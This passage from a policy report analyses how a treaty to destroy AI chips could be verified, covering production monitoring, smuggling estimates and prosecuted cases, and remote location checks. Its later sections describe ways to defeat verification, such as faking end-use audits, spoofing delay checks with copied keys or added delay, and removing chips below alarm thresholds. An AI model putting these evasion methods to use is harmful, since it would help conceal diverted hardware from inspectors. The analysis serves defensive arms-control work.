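Inspectors would need to carry out much the same searches at plant gates as at a datacentre, because the goods are just as small. But there are far fewer plants than datacentres to guard. If a total of 20 fabs, memory plants and packaging plants each needed 30 inspectors, as at Votkinsk, they would need 600 altogether, compared with the 3,750 that American datacentres might need.

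The baseline declaration should also cover unfinished chips by listing loose dies and memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes that a fab finishes a processor die about ten weeks before the complete chip goes on sale. At current growth, chips in those last ten weeks of production have about 18% as much computing power as the existing stock. If both sides destroyed 90% of their chips but let packaging plants finish the chips already in production, the world's stock would grow from 10% of its old size to about 28%.

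A register at the packaging plant would also cover unsold chips, such as the estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia was left with when the United States restricted their sale in April 2025.

### A draft article on production

The proposed treaty article that sets stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips also covers chip production. Inspectors would follow chips from the fabs and HBM plants through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also track key inputs, including EUV machines. They could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though the definition of an AI chip would have to change as designs changed.

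Treaty members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would get no such presumption, partly because a country might join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. Countries outside the treaty could buy neither chips nor equipment.

The article would allow chip production to continue so that the chips could be put to valuable use under supervision. It would control where new chips go but not how many are made. An agreement to destroy chips would need to add a quota, or require owners to destroy as much computing power as they install. Otherwise, new production (N in the formula for residual stock) could offset the destruction without anyone breaking a rule.

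The drafters suggest banning all new AI chips if governments can't monitor production or stop smuggling. Inspectors would still have to visit chip plants to confirm that they had closed or were making only other products.

### Closing lines, converting them or guarding the gates

Closing every advanced fab would be very expensive, since about 90% of their wafers go to products other than the four designers' AI chips. Closing the packaging and HBM lines would stop nearly all production of today's leading AI chips and do much less damage to other industries. It would still harm those lines' other customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, names Apple alongside Nvidia as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced fabrication and packaging.

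A closed line is also a threat if the machines are still there. Removing them would give the other side more warning, because the owner would have to order replacements, install them and get them working. Chen reports that makers of packaging equipment were quoting delivery times of at least seven to nine months in July 2026. A country with hidden spare machines might recover faster, so inspectors would need an equipment register too.

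Converting HBM lines to ordinary DRAM would cost the owners less. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, so its makers could sell more DRAM instead. They would have buyers, because AI demand pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025. But a company could convert the line back, perhaps quickly, if it kept the stacking equipment. Inspectors would have to remove that equipment or stay at the plant.

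If production continues under a quota, inspectors have to stay permanently and count everything. This is the most demanding of the three arrangements to verify, but it would let owners replace chips that fail. For a deep cut, closing the AI packaging lines would be safer, because any AI chip leaving the plant would then be a violation, as any SS-20 missile was under the INF Treaty.

### Trade secrets and foreign plants

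Inspectors often want numbers that chipmakers keep secret. Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose yields, so Epoch AI has to estimate them, but anyone who counted both the good and the bad dies could calculate them exactly. Inspectors might also see which machines a fab uses and in what order. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that governments may find such visits intrusive.

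Managed access would help protect manufacturing secrets. Inspectors could stay out of the rooms where the fab processes its wafers and work where it tests, cuts and ships them. They could also do most of their counting at the packaging plant, where they would learn production volumes but not how to make a die. Governments would still have to accept some loss of secrecy, because inspectors cannot verify output without learning how much a fab produces.

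American inspectors at a Chinese fab would learn which foreign machines and suppliers it depended on, the information US officials would need to tighten export controls. China would probably want a promise that Washington would not use inspection data for that purpose, but it would have no good way to check whether Washington kept the promise.

Most of the plants that supply American companies are outside the United States. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are in Taiwan, and two of the three large HBM makers are South Korean. A treaty between the United States and China could not by itself give inspectors access to those plants. China considers Taiwan part of its territory, so Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to refuse Chinese inspectors. Inspectors from other countries might be more acceptable, perhaps with cameras that sent footage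 to both sides. China would then have to trust a count made by others.

### China's own fabs

Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain, because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. ASML has not been allowed to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines for its advanced chips. A register of EUV machines would cover TSMC's advanced production but not SMIC's. Deep-ultraviolet machines would be harder to register, because fabs also use them for many ordinary products. Machines built in China would be harder still, since no foreign seller would have a record of them.

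Outsiders disagree about how many advanced wafers China makes. SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month for SMIC by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 a month. The two figures may not cover exactly the same processes. At 60 dies per wafer, a gap of 25,000 wafers a month is 1.5 million candidate dies a month, far more than any plausible error in estimating yield would hide.

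The number of places to inspect is also growing. According to the Nikkei report, China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years. Huawei is adding two fabs whose ownership is unclear, and Tom's Hardware reports that they could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. An agreement that listed companies instead of buildings could miss them. Scher and Thiergart recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection for checking claims about chip production. Both would be useful here because a fab needs many skilled workers.

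For now, a shortage of memory limits China's output more than a shortage of processor dies does. In late October 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to the Reuters report that Popa describes. Inspectors would have to count CXMT's finished stacks, because if they counted only what went into its production line, their estimate of its output would be 50% higher if they assumed that 30% of chips worked rather than 20%.

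Epoch AI expects that by 2028, growing Chinese production will make memory less of a constraint on Huawei, and the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will matter more. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China supplied that year, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That would be reassuring in a race, but less so after both sides had destroyed most of their chips and Nvidia's suppliers had closed their production lines.

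Counting at Chinese memory plants would also miss memory that came from elsewhere. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, points out that Huawei already ships its own HBM without naming the source, although no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume. Chinese firms have also been buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Inspectors could catch that memory only when it reached a packaging plant whose location they knew.

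## What chip smuggling under export controls shows

The United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of chips there. Smuggling is the closest thing so far to a real test of tracking AI chips that someone is trying to hide.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Their model covers two routes. On the first, dealers in China sell small lots, and the model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 dealers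 advertising banned chips online, so Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For example, 75 dealers each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year. On the second route, a cloud company outside China buys directly from chip or server makers and sends some of the chips on to China.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

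The median of 660,000 H100e used earlier for China's smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two calculations. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate sales channels. It adjusts that total down for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then up for undetected smuggling, and gives a median of about 530,000. The second, like the CNAS model, starts from dealers in China. It gives about 700,000.

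Much of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the known cases to estimate the total. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so the analysts drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%.

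*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a third figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. This is probably Epoch AI's estimate again, which is 466,000 when counted in chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is also close, but is in H100e.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | Share of China's computing power |
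|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (about 20,000–800,000) | about 100,000 | 10% of training capacity acquired that year (1–40%) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | about 380,000 | 450,000 (190,000–1.3 million) | about 25% of chips inside China |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | about a third (20–60%) |

These estimates agree partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model of dealers. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips.

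For a treaty, the width of Epoch AI's range is a bigger problem than the median. The range spans 1.3 million H100e, which is more than all the computing power China had bought legally or made itself. Suppose China held 2 million H100e, including 660,000 smuggled ones that it left out of its declaration, and destroyed 90% of what it declared. It would keep about 794,000, almost four times the target of 200,000.

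### Three cases and what exposed them

Operation Gatekeeper was an American investigation of a ring that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu pleaded guilty. Two other men charged have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, a business magazine.

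Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo and lied about who would use them, first naming an American customer and later a Thai one. The first shipment reached China with little trouble. In February 2025, agents of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, stopped another shipment in Atlanta. The ring switched to warehouses around New York, where workers disguised the chips before export, and kept going for three more months.

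*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, describes how agents received a tip on 10 May 2025 about chips in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers there relabelling the chips, and BIS removed them. The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million for their return. They also sent six people to check the goods before paying, which gave investigators more names. An employee of one defendant's company cooperated, and shipping records with the same false descriptions pointed to earlier exports. Of the 7,000 chips, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

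The case involving Super Micro, an American server maker, is much larger. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the group's direction in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these went to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, so about 29,000 may have been moved in those few weeks. That is 14% of what China would have left after a 90% cut, and inspectors who visited every three months could have missed all of it.

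Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Prosecutors say the group had already sent the real servers to China and set out non-working copies both times. Surveillance cameras filmed two men preparing the copies.

The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. It described the camera footage, false documents and encrypted messages as evidence, but nothing that an inspector noticed at the warehouse. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

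The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, and the Taiwan manager had not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, attracted suspicion because two sets of records disagreed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells and equalled about 111,000 H100e. These chips could have been in storage or in transit, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anywhere from none to all 50,000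 of them having gone to China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment that connects the two cases. They accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer as separate when it added up their chips, so its list counts some chips twice if the two sets overlap.

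### Where the controls were weak

Smugglers usually get their chips through ordinary sales. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist report that setting up a front company online costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, but investigators can take years to expose one.

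Chip sellers are best placed to spot a suspicious customer but have little reason to look hard. Under US law, an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can fine a company without proving that the company knew what was happening, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller is therefore less likely to be punished if it doesn't know what its customers are doing. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate clear warning signs.

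Nvidia told The Wire China that building datacentres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, partly because Nvidia does not repair restricted chips. The estimates above suggest that many customers bought smuggled chips anyway. Nvidia sells mostly through partners, so it depends on them to check customers. Lenovo says that Hsu deceived it and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities.

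Some of the sellers' employees may have helped smuggle chips. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for server exports to China. They included a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Companies and governments try to catch diversion with end-use checks, in which they visit a buyer to confirm that it still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Super Micro case shows how a buyer might try to pass such a check with fakes, but buyers can also pass with real chips. Grunewald and Fist describe a case reported by The Information in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a Malaysian front. Nvidia required an inspection for an order that size, so the broker rented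 space in a Malaysian datacentre to house the chips. The chips went to China some weeks later. Inspectors who visit once can establish only where the chips are that day, so treaty inspectors would need the permanent gate checks described earlier.

BIS also had very few people to make visits. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported that BIS had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Its enforcement budget that year was $55 million, and Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much. The Wire China reports that BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025. The shortage is one reason some members of Congress want chip locations checked remotely, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require.

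A treaty might need 500 American inspectors for China's datacentres. At the rates quoted earlier, their salaries would total $40 million to $65 million a year, about as much as BIS spent on enforcing all US export controls.

Changes in the rules made enforcement harder still. Smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, and July. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Hsu had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling H200s. If a treaty's list of controlled chips changed this often, inspectors and owners would constantly have grounds for dispute.

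### What a treaty would change

BIS enforces its rules without China's help. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limit its investigations inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal. Under a treaty, both governments would have to look for undeclared chips, and Chinese police could search buildings that American agents cannot enter.

A treaty would also have the register of chips described earlier. Grunewald and Fist have proposed a modest version for export controls, under which anyone who transfers more than 100 controlled chips to or from a foreign location or owner would have to tell BIS within a month. With a full register, inspectors who found an unlisted chip would not need to work out how it got there.

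Existing sales records would be an unreliable basis for that register. Lenovo's paperwork showed Hsu's chips going to American and Thai users. If the United States based its declaration on such records, it would list chips that had already left the country and that it could not show to inspectors. China might conclude that the Americans had hidden them. Smuggling makes the recorded number of chips too high in one country and too low in another, even if neither government is cheating, so both sides would have to find and count the actual chips.

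Deep cuts would also make smuggling more profitable. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips already sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the original price, and the price would probably rise if both countries destroyed most of their stock. Dealers in countries outside the treaty would then have a strong reason to supply chips.

The smuggling cases differ most from a case in which a government hides its own chips. Private smugglers needed a foreign seller, freight companies, warehouses and customs forms, all of which left records or witnesses in countries where police were investigating. A government could leave its chips where they already were. No outside seller would ask questions, and officials could write false records on genuine forms. The government could also classify the site, choose staff for their loyalty and imprison anyone who talked, and it would not need to make a profit.

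Outside researchers would have less evidence too. Grunewald and Fist point out that researchers could trace smuggled chips in Russia's weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware. Nobody in China has a similar reason to gather evidence, and anyone who tried would risk retaliation from the security services. Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is therefore probably too high for chips that a state is hiding.

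Large secret programmes are vulnerable because many people know about them. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would fill more than 500 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks and need guards, electricians and engineers to operate. Suppose 500 people knew about it and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, in the first year and 92% over five years. If fear of the police cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the five-year figure would fall to 22%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the chance of exposure depends on whether people feel able to report what they know.

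A government could also use private smuggling as an excuse. If inspectors found 5,000 unlisted chips in a warehouse, the host government could blame criminals, and the other side might be unable to prove otherwise. The treaty could avoid that argument by making each government responsible for every unlisted chip on its territory, whoever put it there. A government that found and reported the chips itself should face lighter consequences, because otherwise it would have a reason to cover up other people's smuggling.

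### Amnesties, buybacks and rewards

Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them for the baseline declaration. Many Chinese owners might fear the US government more than their own, because American prosecutors could use a list of smuggled chips to build cases and US officials could use it to blacklist companies. An amnesty might give owners 90 days to register chips without punishment by either government, after which anyone who had not registered would face heavy penalties.

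The United States would have to decide how much to forgive. It could forgive people who merely own smuggled chips and still prosecute the brokers who organised the trade. Chinese authorities could pass on serial numbers without owners' names, but Nvidia's records would still link many of those numbers to a first buyer, and investigators could try to trace the chips from that buyer to later owners. Some owners would probably not risk registering their chips unless the United States promised not to use the register in court.

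An amnesty also offers owners little if their chips are then destroyed. Buybacks like those Krueger suggests would compensate them, but the price would have to beat the black market's. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro servers work out to about $17,700 per H100e. At 1.5 to 2 times that price, buying all 660,000 smuggled H100e would cost roughly $18 billion to $23 billion. A generous price might tempt people to smuggle in more chips to sell, so the scheme should accept only chips that were in the country before an agreed date. Owners whose paperwork was false from the start would have difficulty proving that.

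Rewards could encourage reports from people who own no chips but know where some are. Grunewald told The Wire China that whoever reported the Gatekeeper scheme did so "out of the goodness of their heart". He would prefer to pay informants a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crime. By Grunewald and Fist's count, the agency has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, with each receiving 10–30% of the penalty, and has received tips from at least 130 countries. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would create a similar programme for export controls.

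Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such suits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion that the United States recovered in 2022 under its main law against defrauding the government.

Under a treaty, a government caught hiding chips might refuse to pay penalties, so the two sides could set up a fund for rewards in advance. At $17,700 each, 10,000 hidden H100e would be worth $177 million, so a reward of 10% would be about $18 million. The fund should pay only after inspectors find the chips. Otherwise, people could earn money from false reports, and one side could use paid tips to get inspectors into the other's secret sites.

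Informants would need protection as well as money. Grunewald and Fist recommend confidentiality, anonymous reporting through a lawyer and, in some cases, American visas. These measures might be enough for a warehouse worker in Malaysia who suspected a private smuggler. But an engineer who reported the secret government site where he worked would face prison, and any relatives who stayed behind could suffer too. A treaty could require both countries to legalize reporting hidden chips to inspectors, but a government that was already hiding chips could break that promise as well.

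## Tests of location tracking and tamper-resistant hardware

Informants and customs records usually expose smuggling only after chips have gone missing. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely, and for hardware that shows whether somebody has moved or replaced it. Some of this technology is already on sale, but its designers mostly meant it to guard against smugglers, thieves and hackers. Treaty verifiers would have to deal with a government that controls the building housing the chips and perhaps the chipmaker too.

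### How a delay check works

The leading form of location verification depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A basic version has five steps:

1. The chipmaker stores a secret key in each chip and gives the matching public key to whoever will do the checking.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
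4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was random.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

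from the server. A one-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within 100 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Academic tests of this approach have achieved a median error of under 100 km.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot easily make it seem closer. The main exception is a radio link, which some financial traders already use because signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A chip that answered over such a link in one millisecond could be up to 150 km away.

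The server also cannot safely subtract the time the chip takes to sign, because the owner might find a way to make signing faster. If the server subtracts 0.5 milliseconds but signing takes only 0.1, the spare 0.4 milliseconds would let the owner move the chip 40 km farther away undetected.

Dorsey reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100s. Existing chips may need only an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) put the cost at under $1 million, less than the price of 40 H100s.

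### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the broadest comparison. It compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The geolocation methods include satellite positioning, estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

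Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and delay checks currently met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate enough or too hard to verify. Satellite positioning signals, for example, are weak indoors, and a cheap transmitter can imitate them.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two remaining methods. In every scenario, delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET still recommends adding a small number of physical inspections, and Feldgoise warned that delay checks have serious limitations.

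CSET's cost result may not apply to a treaty. It concerns the United States enforcing its own export rules, which requires sending someone to a foreign datacentre for every inspection. If inspectors already lived beside the site, checking another rack would add little cost. CSET also set a lower goal than a treaty would need. Feldgoise wants to generate leads and disrupt large smuggling rings, and considers it impossible to prevent smuggling completely.

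Accuracy would be a bigger obstacle. CSET estimates that delay checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait from the datacentres in Johor. It is also not enough to distinguish two datacentres in the same city. A side could move chips from a declared datacentre to a hidden one 15 km away, and the chips could keep responding to the checks as before.

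### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can perform a version of the delay check. Customers install software that collects data from their GPUs, and the tool estimates which country the GPUs are in from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a TechInformed article based on a Reuters report. Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPU health and performance.

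On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 datacentre GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped by October 2025, and it must be a smaller share of all the chips shipped to date, because Nvidia has sold many more since. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to a cloud company that refused.

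Nvidia lists Fleet Intelligence as supporting its Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only on the last two. Attestation is a signed report that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Without it, a server has less assurance that a reply came from the right chip, so the check is weaker for Hopper, the oldest of the three. Hopper chips do have attestation hardware, which Nvidia built to protect customers' data, according to a talk description from the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Nvidia might be able to extend the feature to them.

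Hopper chips are particularly important for a treaty with China because they include the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally and the H100s that smugglers favoured in 2024.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make checks of this kind compulsory for exports. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the act would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before they left the United States and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

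The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, emphasises that the bill does not require a way to disable chips remotely or when they leave a permitted area. The fund says datacentres that stay disconnected from the internet could have periodic on-site audits instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a House co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do the tracking. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility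 harder to believe, at least for newer chips and country-level accuracy.

The bill became eligible for a vote of the full House on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. By 8 December the House had added it to its annual defence bill, along with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It was not yet law, but Congress was on track to pass all three bills within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

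*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip's location reveals little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster that an intermediary runs for China. This is a serious problem for export controls, which are meant to limit who benefits from the chips. It matters less for a destruction treaty that counts chips by location, but the objection would apply in full if the treaty counted them by user.

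### What delay checks would miss under a treaty

Delay checks provide no information about chips in a warehouse, in a shipping container or on a repair bench, because a chip cannot answer without power. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also finds that they give little visibility during shipping and storage. American investigators have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Treaty inspectors could openly attach trackers to declared shipments and seal the containers. Because a tracker shows only the container's location, inspectors would still have to check the chips on arrival.

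A side could also keep a hidden datacentre off the internet, so that no outside server could reach its chips. If those chips were undeclared, nobody would expect them to respond. Delay checks therefore help keep track of declared chips but do almost nothing to find undeclared ones.

The check also fails if somebody copies a chip's secret key, because a small, cheap device in the declared building could then answer for the chip while the chip worked elsewhere. Academic researchers have extracted signing keys from recent server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, but each side would have that access to millions of its own chips. Thieves can also steal keys from the company that issues them. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in 2022 took two certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to make malicious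 programs look genuine. Those certificates were not used to identify chips, but the theft shows that a chipmaker's identification keys may be vulnerable too.

A dishonest chipmaker could cheat without stealing anything by putting the same key in two chips, then declaring one and hiding the other. The declared chip would pass every check. The United States would have to worry about this with Huawei's Ascend chips, since Huawei would issue their keys. China would have the same worry about chips from Nvidia or Google. Inspectors could reduce the risk for new chips by watching packaging plants install the keys, but they could not do that for chips already in use.

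China has a further reason to distrust American firmware. After US politicians called for location verification, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether its chips had backdoors, or hidden ways to bypass their security. Nvidia said they did not, according to Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening security, but Chinese officials would want to verify this themselves. They would need to read the firmware's source code, confirm that it matched what was running on the chips, and repeat both checks after every update. US officials would have to do the same for Huawei's firmware.

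Doing less inside the chip could reduce this dependence. Inspectors could install their own server in each declared datacentre and connect it to the racks with a short cable they had measured themselves. A round trip of 0.02 milliseconds would, in principle, place a chip within 2 km of the server. But signing a reply may take longer than that, so the chip would have to send a quick answer based on its secret key and sign it afterwards.

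Inspectors should take the first timing measurements during the initial count. Otherwise, an operator could add half a millisecond of artificial delay from the first day, then remove the delay when moving chips to a building up to 50 km away. The recorded times would look unchanged.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes checks between neighbouring systems. In a datacentre, each chip could check that the others in its rack were still close by and detect if one disappeared. These checks could pass even if a side moved the whole rack, so inspectors would still need their own server in the building.

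### When silence should trigger a visit

Even an imperfect delay check is useful if a missing response leads to a closer look. IAPS proposes using delay checks as a first alarm, followed by video or an on-site inspection. Under a treaty, a chip that stopped responding could count as missing until its owner presented it.

Inspectors could not investigate every silent chip the same day. At the fault rate Meta reported, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day. Inspectors could instead set an alarm for 45 or more newly silent chips in one day. If faults were independent, the alarm would go off by chance about once every 14 years at a single site, or 11 times a year across 150 sites. But a broken switch or cooling pump can stop hundreds of chips at once, so operators would report those failures and repair them within an agreed time.

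A side could stay below the alarm threshold by removing chips slowly. At three working chips a day, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of setting off the alarm within three months. But every silent chip would have to be in the locked cage for failed hardware, so when inspectors counted the cage after three months, the site would be about 270 chips short.

The response to a large alarm could follow a fixed timetable:

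1. Within an hour, the operator explains the outage and lists the affected serial numbers.
2. Within six hours, the operator shows the racks on live video, with inspectors choosing where to point the camera.
3. Any chips still silent after 24 hours must be available for inspectors to examine in person.
4. If inspectors cannot get in, the treaty counts the chips as diverted until the owner proves otherwise.

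These times are illustrative. The video call should not be treated as conclusive, because CSET judged video inspections not secure enough on their own. The third step would apply automatically, so neither side would have to make an accusation.

Inspectors could occasionally run a wake-up test on stored chips. They would choose 60 serial numbers at random, the sample size calculated earlier for detecting a 5% shortfall, and the owner would have to connect those chips to a test server and get valid replies. The owner should have only a few hours to do this, which is too little time to bring chips back from another site. The test would be inconvenient at a large warehouse, but it would also catch dead chips substituted for working ones.

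### Seals, fingerprints and off-switches

Other hardware could cover some of the gaps that delay checks leave. The available technologies differ in how mature they are and whether they work without power.

| Technology | Stage of development | Useful on a chip without power? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | In use for decades at nuclear sites | Yes |
| Electronic fingerprints | Sold in smart cards and other small chips | No |
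| Surface fingerprints | Mostly laboratory research | Yes |
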